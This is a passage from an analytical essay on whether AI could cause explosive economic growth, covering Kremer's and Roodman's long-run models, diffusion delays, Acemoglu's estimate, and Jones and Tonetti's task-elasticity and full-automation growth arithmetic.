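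The 2% record is still weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from one country, and Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the trend is less striking in England and the rest of Western Europe. The record also starts in 1870, which leaves out most of the nineteenth-century rise in the growth of income per person, from about 0.5% to 2% a year. Steady growth has also required the number of researchers to grow exponentially, which will be hard to sustain as population growth slows. Jones himself calls a continuation of the 2% trend the worst case, and expects AI to change the economy profoundly over the next 25 years, though not necessarily the next five.

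### Kremer's model

Davidson uses estimates in which growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this kind of speedup with a model in which a larger population improves technology faster, which lets the population grow further.

1. Output depends on technology *A* and population *p*, while the amount of land is fixed. It equals *A* × *p*ᵅ, where *α* is below 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds a little less than the one before.
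2. Population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births only just replace deaths. Better technology therefore produces more people, who are no richer than their ancestors. If *α* is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people.
3. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Technology therefore grows at the rate *k* × *p*, where *k* is research productivity per person.

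Putting these together gives

growth rate of population = *k* × *p* / (1 − *α*),

so a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose 1 billion people grow at 1% a year. They take about 50 years to become 2 billion, another 25 to become 4 billion and another 12.5 to become 8 billion. The doublings keep getting shorter, and after a century the population is infinite. In 1960 three engineers fitted a curve of this type to real data and, presumably as a joke, predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

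The equation fits most of history surprisingly well. Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and found that population growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people.

| Starting year | Population | Actual growth per year in the following period | Growth at 0.52 points per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.002% |
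| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Kremer also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island after the last ice age. If more people means more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' technology ranked in exactly the order of their land area, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

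That is good evidence that population matters, but five regions are too few to separate its effect from other causes. Davidson notes, for example, that Eurasia seems to have started with more plants and animals worth domesticating. Also, when Kremer fitted the model to the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the Americas' actual population density.

### Extrapolating to 2047

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) applied a similar idea to world output, which rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to about $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). Roodman gives an example of why growth can accelerate. If an economy doubles its workers, their skills and its capital, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. It can then invest four times as much as before, which is enough to triple everything, and output rises ninefold.

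The full model adds random shocks, to allow for events like plagues and wars. Roodman fitted it to the historical data and simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019. Output became infinite in nearly all of them, with 2047 as the median year. Roodman reports the same median in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026). He doesn't think output will become infinite, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as explode.

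Davidson uses the same history more cautiously, as does *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Both draw from it a feedback loop, in which more workers produce more ideas and more ideas support more workers, and then consider whether AI could restart it. Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century above 10%, based on a chance above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and a chance above one in three that explosive growth follows if it does. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even.

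### Old data and falling birth rates

Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BC and 1900 are estimates from McEvedy and Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky." Roodman's output figures are hardly independent evidence, because most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so early output is roughly population times a constant. For example, his first data point is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each.

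The basic claim that growth was once much slower holds up despite the poor data. Kremer shows that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the pattern, and three other sets of estimates give similar results. The data are too rough, though, to show whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps. According to Davidson, most research on very long-run growth describes a single transition around the Industrial Revolution, and one of Roodman's own tests also suggests this. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, even after he added the earlier data.

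The 2047 date depends on growth having followed a smooth curve. If growth rose in jumps, the past shows that it can jump again but provides very little evidence about when.

The bigger problem is that growth stopped accelerating. The world economy's annual growth rate took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about 500 to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the time needed for the next tenfold rise had shrunk in the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and the economy would have been growing 30% a year by the 1940s. It still grows at about 3%. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, while Kremer's line would predict a rate above 4% for today's population.

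Kremer's explanation is that technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, so incomes rise, and at high incomes people choose smaller families. Davidson dates the change in the richest countries to around 1880. After that, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population, which broke the feedback.

An idea production function that Kremer took from Jones's early work can fit both periods. In it, technology grows at the rate

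*k* × *p*^*λ* / *A*^(1 − *φ*),

where *λ* describes how much additional people help and *φ* describes how much existing knowledge helps. When *φ* is below 1, ideas get harder to find. Kremer's estimates are *λ* = 1.2 and *φ* = 0.4. If population responds to technology, as it did for most of history, these numbers produce accelerating growth. If population grows 1% a year whatever happens to output, technology growth settles at 1.2 × 1% / 0.6, which is 2%.

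So the 2% record and the long acceleration are compatible. Under this equation, they differ in whether a richer world gets more researchers. However, Kremer chose the two numbers to match the two periods, so the fit doesn't test the theory. The acceleration may instead have ended because ideas suddenly became much harder to find. Davidson thinks falling birth rates are the likelier cause, because in several growth models the acceleration would have continued if population had kept responding to output. But those are the models in dispute, and the acceleration has ended only once.

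### AI workers in place of extra people

If falling birth rates broke the feedback loop, AI could restore it, because companies can use their profits to buy more computers but not to increase the adult population. If AI systems could do everything workers and researchers do, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Davidson argues that the default expectation should then be that growth accelerates, as it did before 1880.

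In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu argues that electricity and computers didn't raise growth because they made workers more productive without completely replacing them, so the number of people still limited the supply of new ideas. Clancy isn't convinced, because machines that companies could buy in any quantity replaced dockworkers and human "computers", freeing people for other work, and growth still didn't speed up.

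The 150-year record is therefore strong evidence about inventions that take over some of what people do, but not about a machine that could take over all of it. The older record is also limited as evidence about AI. Kremer's results show the effect of adding people, and an extra person in 1500 could farm, build, trade and raise children as well as invent things. An AI that writes excellent software but can't run a laboratory experiment or fix a pipe can do only part of what a person can. If AI remains that limited, the 150-year record of 2% growth is the better guide.

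The same theory also gives a reason to doubt that growth will stay at 2%. The United Nations expects population growth to slow greatly this century, and Davidson expects growth in income per person to slow too unless AI or something else provides more researchers. Someone who accepts Kremer's account should therefore expect growth to fall without AI and possibly to rise sharply with it. Growth would stay at 2% for another century only if something balanced these two effects.

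### Why electric motors took decades

Electrification is the standard example of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David found that productivity statistics showed little sign of electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

Factory owners had practical reasons for being slow to adopt electric motors. A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The big gains came only when owners gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. That required new buildings and new ways of organizing, hiring and training workers, who now had more freedom in how they did their jobs. Each industry had to experiment to find out what worked.

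The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays more broadly in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. The average also includes many poor countries, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast for the United States.

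Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of households. Steam engines added only about 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years in the mid-nineteenth century, and 0.38% a year for the next 20.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, people's decisions to use those products, and the wider changes in firms, habits and laws that follow. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a set of slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. A large language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who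 make simple apps with AI are early adopters.

Each stage has its own delays. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can kill people, while the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered its games in hours by playing against itself. Much of the knowledge a company relies on has also never been written down by its employees, so an AI can't read it.

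These delays remain even when a product becomes available to everyone overnight. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5% of their hours.

Besiroglu replies in Asterisk that past automation replaced small pieces of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, while an AI that can do whatever a person can would need far fewer changes. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison with electric motors, because offices already have ways to give work to a new employee, whereas factories built for steam had no place for separate motors. The objection is weaker for AI that still needs people to check its work, and a hospital would have to satisfy regulators in either case. But the sepsis tool is a narrow product of an older kind, so its failure is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals could use a system that works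 like a doctor.

### Adoption inside an AI laboratory

Alignment researchers who expect a fast takeoff can accept nearly all of this history, but they reply that an AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for others to adopt its systems. When it finishes a better model, its researchers can use it the same day to write code, run experiments and design the next model. Jones also describes this loop, in which people can tell AI to find better algorithms and design better chips once it can do most coding.

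Most of these causes of delay are weak in an AI laboratory. The researchers already work on computers, so there is no factory to rebuild. They understand the technology and have strong reasons to try it. A failed experiment wastes computing time rather than injuring a patient, and researchers often find out quickly whether a change worked. No regulator has to approve a new way of debugging code. Some delay will remain, because people have to learn which results to trust, but a delay of decades seems very unlikely. So the slow spread of electrification doesn't show that AI research must speed up slowly. Whether AI makes researchers much faster is a separate question, because a laboratory can adopt a tool immediately and gain little from it.

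Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take over AI research gradually, but they accept that AI systems might improve themselves and produce "unbounded speedups in methods". They say their argument would still hold, because it concerns the steps after invention.

Faster research at AI laboratories doesn't shorten the time other businesses take to adopt the results. Suppose automated research produces a system in 2030 that would otherwise have arrived in 2040, and businesses take 20 years to reorganize around it. The economy gets the full benefit in 2050 instead of 2060, but the change still takes 20 years. Anyone who predicts explosive growth soon after a breakthrough also has to explain why businesses would adopt this technology much faster than earlier ones. The AI might be good enough to do the reorganizing, or new companies built around it might replace the old ones, but neither follows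 from how quickly a laboratory uses its own software.

Slow adoption may not reassure alignment researchers, because some harms don't need widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so slow adoption would give society time to respond. But Jones notes that someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Only the attacker would need to be using the AI.

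## Growth models in which human tasks limit output

Many economists expect AI's gains to be modest even after everyone has adopted it, because production would still depend on tasks that only people can do well. Slow adoption, by contrast, only delays the gains from a technology. Economists have turned the argument about human tasks into growth models, which show which numbers it depends on.

### Acemoglu's estimate

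The best-known low estimate is Acemoglu's, from the 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The method is a single multiplication:

rise in TFP ≈ share of costs in the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

If AI affects tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs and makes them 12% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.6% fewer resources. Partridge's *No need to run from the robots* gives Acemoglu's own result as a rise of 0.6–0.8% over a decade, which works out to the 0.07 percentage points a year mentioned earlier. Acemoglu told Partridge that all such predictions, including his own, are hugely uncertain.

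Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth. An estimate ten times as large as Acemoglu's requires AI to affect more tasks, save more on each one, or both. For example, if AI affected 20% of costs and saved 35% on them, TFP would rise 7% over the decade.

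Acemoglu has hardly changed his estimate since. In June 2026 he expected AI to add about 0.55% to TFP over ten years and 1–1.5% to GDP, with businesses profitably automating about 5% of tasks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). He does see an "acceleration" around the start of 2026, when AI agents became much better at coding and simple cognitive work (MIT News). But he thinks most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks, which aren't typical of the economy.

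Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. His low estimate therefore rests largely on a forecast of AI's capabilities, so someone who expects AGI by 2030 can agree with his multiplication without accepting the 5%.

The multiplication is a good approximation when the savings are moderate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's economic scenarios, gives an example in which labor accounts for 60% of costs. AI can help with 30% of the work people do, they use it 40% of the time, and it makes that work about 36% cheaper. The multiplication gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, and the exact answer in the paper's model is 2.9%.

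For small cost savings, the formula holds whatever the task elasticity is, so Acemoglu's estimate doesn't depend on weak links. The formula breaks down when AI makes a task almost free, because the effect on output then depends heavily on whether more of that task can make up for less of the others.

### Why every task is essential

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti built their model for cases like this. In it, either machines or people can do any given task, and companies use whichever is cheaper. A machine can completely replace a person within a task, but more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Total output is

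*Y* = (sum of *αᵢYᵢ*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)),

where *Yᵢ* is how much of task *i* gets done, *αᵢ* is how important the task is, and *σ* is the task elasticity.

The equation is much easier to read when *σ* is 0.5. With two equally important tasks, such as diagnosis and nursing in the hospital described earlier, it becomes

1/patients = 1/diagnosis + 1/nursing.

Suppose the hospital can provide 200 units of each, which lets it treat 100 patients. If AI raises diagnosis to 2,000 units, the hospital can treat 182. With unlimited diagnosis, it can treat at most 200. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks become unlimited, although the limit varies.

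This also changes how the hospital spends its money, and so how fast it can improve. Suppose diagnosis and nursing each start at half of the budget, with productivity growing 20% a year in diagnosis and 0.5% in nursing. The hospital's overall productivity initially grows about 10% a year. After 26 years, diagnosis has become 100 times cheaper relative to nursing and takes up 9% of the budget, so overall growth has fallen to about 2%. After 52 years, overall growth is about 0.7% because the hospital spends almost nothing on diagnosis, even though productivity there is still growing 20% a year.

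This is the Baumol effect, also called cost disease, which Nordhaus looked for in US consumption data. The hospital can avoid it only by automating nursing too.

### Infinitely productive machines

To show how strong the limit is, Jones and Tonetti suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes.

1. Divide tasks into those that become automated and the rest. Before automation, the first group accounts for a share *s* of costs and the second for 1 − *s*.
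2. In competitive markets, these cost shares are also the two groups' shares of the sum inside the brackets in the output equation.
3. When *σ* is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative. A task done in infinite amounts therefore contributes zero to the sum, which shrinks to 1 − *s* of its old value.
4. Raising this to the outer power gives the gain in output:

new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

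The table shows output as a multiple of its old level for different elasticities. Software is about 2% of US GDP. The cognitive work in the second row makes up half of all labor, or a third of GDP.

| Tasks automated | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
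| Nearly everything (95%) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Free, unlimited software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 19% at an elasticity of 0.3, but would more than triple it at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, no task is essential, so the gain would be infinite even from software alone.

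These gains would probably be larger, because the estimates assume that nothing else changes. If machines did all the cognitive work, half of all labor would be free to move to the remaining human tasks. Suppose these people were as good at those tasks as the people already there. The number of people doing them would double, and at an elasticity of 0.3, output would rise about 48% instead of 19%, even with no extra equipment. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the gain might start near 19% and grow.

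Korinek and colleagues include this movement of workers and additional investment, and they use an elasticity of 0.5. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with an elasticity of 0.3, gives a smaller gain even when all of today's cognitive work is automated.

The formula also doesn't include time. It limits how much richer automation can make an economy, but the annual growth rate depends on how quickly the automation happens. The next table spreads three of the gains above over different periods. The growth rates shown exclude any growth that would have happened anyway.

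| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 times | 1.8% a year | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 3.6 times | 13.7% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 20 times | 34.9% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Even with the strict elasticity of 0.3, automating 95% of costs within a decade would mean nearly 14% extra growth a year. This would be a level effect, but growth during that decade would be the fastest any leading economy has ever had. So weak links alone can't justify a forecast of 3% growth, and the forecaster also has to believe that automation will be slow.

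### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used past US growth to estimate how fast automation has been. In their accounting, automating a task doesn't raise productivity right away. Companies switch from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. If a robot costs as much as a welder today and improves 3.6% a year faster, it will be about 30% cheaper in ten years.

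TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = improvement in people and everything else + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

For US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. The researchers also needed to know how many tasks businesses had automated. No statistical agency collects this data, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about 33% of private business tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

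With these figures, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and everything else contributed about −0.1 points. People hardly improved in this accounting because it credits better computers to the tasks that computers do, and because official TFP statistics already remove the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti think that a graduate today, working without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

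They then calculated what would have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Because of the Baumol effect, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

The 87% depends on two uncertain inputs, the elasticity and ChatGPT's estimates of how fast tasks were automated. At an elasticity of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, which would mean that TFP fell. The automation estimates matter even more. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and people and everything else could account for nearly all the growth. Jones and Tonetti also have to assume that businesses tend to automate tasks with above-average labor costs. They defend this by pointing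 out that tasks that are hard for people, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines.

In their January 2026 draft, the researchers called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. That draft attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to continued automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February seminar, attributed about half of past economic growth to automation. The 87% figure comes from the March draft. An AI model's account of how Americans ran their factories in 1957 is a shaky basis for any of these figures, although the general idea that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks is plausible without it.

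### Two simulations

The second half of the paper uses these estimates to simulate a future economy that spends a fixed share of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks still done by people slow it down.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern for private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the other simulation, every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry did, which is 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income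 becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless there are essential tasks that only people can ever do.

Jones and Tonetti measure the feedback by how much further output per person eventually rises when a 1% rise in output funds extra research. In the historical simulation, the figure is 0.95%. That increase pays for research that adds another 0.90%, and so on, with each round slightly smaller than the last, for a total of 19%. With population growing 1% a year, growth in income per person therefore heads towards 19% a year, but takes far longer than a century to get close. In the computer simulation, the figure is 2.06%, so each round is about twice as large as the last and growth explodes.

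Even then, weak links slow the explosion. The full model takes almost 40 years to reach infinity, compared with 23 years for a simple equation that has the same feedback and starting growth rate but no separate tasks.

Jones and Tonetti ran the historical simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, people must always do 3% of tasks and growth eventually falls to 0.5%. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years. If this model is right, decades of GDP data won't show whether explosive growth is coming.

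The computer simulation is less useful for predicting when a growth explosion will happen than for estimating how long one takes once machines everywhere start improving as quickly as it assumes. It starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2% a year, a rate the US economy hasn't sustained since.

Jones presented newer simulations in May 2026, in which growth on past patterns was about 0.1 percentage points higher than in the March draft and the fast case reached 13% by 2040. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a version of the paper available by July used a task elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3, and its fast case also reached 13% by 2040. A lower elasticity should slow growth, so something else in the fast case must have changed too.

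Conversable Economist describes an example from Jones's article in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises 19%. The formula gives the same result when the elasticity of substitution is 0.2. At 0.3, the same automation would raise GDP by 35%.

Jones summarizes this work in the May slides as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!", although people sometimes cite it as evidence against explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti accept the same feedback loop as the alignment researchers but disagree with them about how long the last human tasks will delay it.

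### How large is the task elasticity?

Nobody has measured the task elasticity directly for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labor, which economists have studied for decades. They cite a review of this research that favors a value of 0.3, and two recent papers that find 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7.

They treat these figures as upper limits for the task elasticity. When wages rise, a company can do less of its labor-intensive tasks or automate some of them. The capital-labor elasticity includes both responses, while the task elasticity includes only the first. The reasoning is sound, but the task elasticity could still be anything up to about 0.7.

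Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate of how easily three broad groups of occupations replace one another. They note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Jones, who co-wrote both papers, worked with values from 0.2 to 0.5 within a single year. The papers have different purposes, so this isn't inconsistent, but the choice of value matters a lot when automation is extreme. With 95% of costs automated, the economy becomes 2.1 times as large at 0.2 and 20 times as large at 0.5.

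Jones and Tonetti also cite as evidence the falling share of income that goes to computers. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall when computers get cheaper. In US private business, the share fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. But it rose in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, presumably because they were taking over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh the price effect. The share depends on both the elasticity and the speed of automation, so you can't infer either one from the share alone.

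The elasticity may also be higher over longer periods. A hospital can't replace nurses with diagnoses this year, but over 30 years, better research could produce a vaccine for an illness that now requires nursing. People want to be healthy, and nursing is only one way to achieve that. Estimates based on how companies respond to wages over a few years would miss most of this substitution.

Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer. In their model, every task is something people have always needed, and inventions are new ways of doing it. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. A vaccine could count as a new way for machines to care for patients, which would raise the rate of automation without changing the elasticity. This classification is reasonable, but it means the past rate of automation has to reflect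 how good society will be at inventing ways around its bottlenecks. If AI is unusually good at this, the past rate is too low to use for the future.

A fixed list of tasks also leaves out new kinds of human work. In an interview with Cowen (2026), *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Acemoglu says that 40–50% of the work people do in the US today is related to new tasks. He credits such tasks with much of the wage growth after the Second World War. Their effect on growth in a weak-link model isn't obvious. New tasks give displaced workers something valuable to do, but Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, adding another one can lower output.

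### Replies from people who expect faster growth

In response to the January draft, Coey objects that the model contains little about AI and that a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. He suggests several changes, some more important than others.

One way to change the model is to add digital workers as a separate input, which companies could build as fast as they could afford to. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, and a digital worker is just a machine that is good at many tasks. Adding digital workers would speed up growth only if they took over human tasks faster than the simulations assume.

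Coey also expects companies to aim their research at bottlenecks because that is most profitable, whereas the model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all automated tasks at the same rate. But companies have long had this incentive. Nursing and childcare have been expensive for a long time, and anyone who automated them would have become rich. The historical rate of automation already includes the results of efforts to do so. Coey's objection therefore changes the forecast only if AI makes research on hard-to-automate tasks more successful as well as more profitable.

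The objection with the largest long-run effect is that AI could change the research process itself. The model assumes that ideas get harder to find at the rate economists have estimated from past data, with *φ* (how much existing knowledge helps) at −2. Coey thinks AI could raise *φ* by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Raising it to −1 would increase the feedback number in the historical simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, so growth would eventually explode. But a rough calculation with the simple equation puts the explosion more than a century away, even before weak links slow it down. Better research alone changes where this economy ends up much more than it changes the next 30 years. (Coey's related complaint, that the model can't represent AI improving itself, concerns a feedback loop inside AI research.)

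He also questions the assumption that machines either do a task or leave it entirely to people. Many people now use AI to do their own jobs better. In the simulations, people improve at their tasks by only 0.5% a year, a number Jones and Tonetti say they chose by "introspection". If AI tools raised that rate to 3%, growth could never settle below 3%, even if some tasks always needed a person.

Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, rejects the automation rates more directly. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He argues that past automation was slow because engineers had to build a different machine for each task, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring an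 old building, for at least several decades. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030, and he thinks AI will by then outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

McCluskey is right that past automation rates can't rule this out, any more than the 150-year record of 2% growth can. But his forecast requires automation to be far faster than in the past. By the ChatGPT estimates, people still did about 19% of private business tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with the historical 1.7%. Even in computer manufacturing, the rate was only about 4%. McCluskey's evidence for such a jump comes mostly from cognitive benchmarks, such as the length of task an AI can complete. He says he expects the pattern to extend to physical work,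 which includes the human tasks that matter most to his argument.

McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labor no longer limits output, but this goes too far. He expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and an essential input that is hard to expand limits output in the same way whether it is electricity or nursing. Replacing people would remove the Baumol effect caused by slow human improvement, but the extent to which energy limited growth would still depend on how easily other inputs could replace it. One important difference from labor is that robots can expand the energy supply by building more power plants.

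## Growth models in which machines replace all labor

In the weak-link models, growth is slower because people still have to do some tasks. If machines could do everything, including nursing, plumbing and research, human labor would no longer limit output. Growth could then be much faster than it is today, depending on how quickly machines could make more machines and how much of its output a society spent on building them.

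### Why labor limits growth

A country can use its output to make more machines but not more adults, and machines are much less useful without people to run them. A taxi company with 100 drivers and 100 cars gains almost nothing from a 150th car. A whole economy has more ways to use extra equipment, but the gains still shrink as equipment is added. When capital earns a third of all income, the usual equation implies that doubling the capital stock with the same workers raises output by only about 26%. Wear and tear doubles, so as capital accumulates, eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines and growth stops. Rich countries have avoided this by making each worker more productive.

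If taxis drive themselves, a company can add cars without hiring drivers, and each new car carries as many passengers as the others, provided that enough people want a ride. If machines can do all the work in an economy, including building machines, the economy can build its own workforce. Twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the extra output can be used to double the number of machines again. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that growth speeds up radically under almost any standard assumptions once capital can replace labor closely enough, while labor's share of income falls towards zero.

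These models also show that machines can eventually replace all labor even if robots don't get cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $150,000 a year to own and run, and the average worker costs $60,000, so nobody buys the robot. If wages rise 2% a year, the worker becomes more expensive after about 46 years. This is a good argument that full automation will come at some point if such machines are possible, but it gives no reason to expect it in the 2030s.

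### How fast machines could multiply

A short calculation gives the growth rate of a fully automated economy.

1. Next year's capital stock is this year's stock plus investment, minus whatever wears out.
2. Investment is a share *s* of output *Y*, and a share *d* of the capital stock *K* wears out each year. The stock therefore changes by *sY* − *dK*.
3. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital. Since machines do all the work, output is proportional to capital and grows at the same rate:

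growth = *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *d*.

Growth is the investment share times output per unit of capital, minus depreciation. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, its capital stock is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of that stock wears out each year. Growth is then 20%/2.5 − 5%, or only 3% a year, which is about the world economy's current rate. If the economy instead invests 40% and its capital stock is worth one year of output, growth is 35%.

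| Capital stock, in years of output | Growth if investment is 20% | Growth if investment is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 75% |

Full automation lets the slowest economy in this table keep growing at 3% without new inventions, which an economy of human workers can't do. But explosive growth also requires machines that produce a lot relative to their cost, and usually high investment.

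Trammell and Korinek interpret output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number rises, growth accelerates. If it rises 5% each year, an economy that starts out growing 3% a year would be growing 16% a year after two decades.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast automated industry could copy itself. It finds that with today's production methods and no human labor, industry could double in about a year. This is the fastest rate for an economy that concentrates on the industries needed to make more machines, and today's economy would take several years to shift its production that way. Growing that fast would also leave almost nothing for consumers. By the growth equation, if the whole economy used capital this efficiently but invested only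 20% of its output, it would grow roughly 10–16% a year. Growing 30% a year would require investing between a third and a half of output.

Depreciation could also be higher than 5%. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that fast progress makes last year's AI chips obsolete before they break, and that investors will want compensation for the loss. At 20% depreciation, the economy that would have grown 35% grows only 20%. This probably overstates the slowdown, because an obsolete chip still does as many calculations as when it was new. Its resale value falls much faster than its output, so obsolescence mainly affects how willing people are to invest.

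### When machines also produce ideas

In the models so far, technology either stays fixed or improves at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu add research, and their main argument is easiest to follow if we imagine doubling everything.

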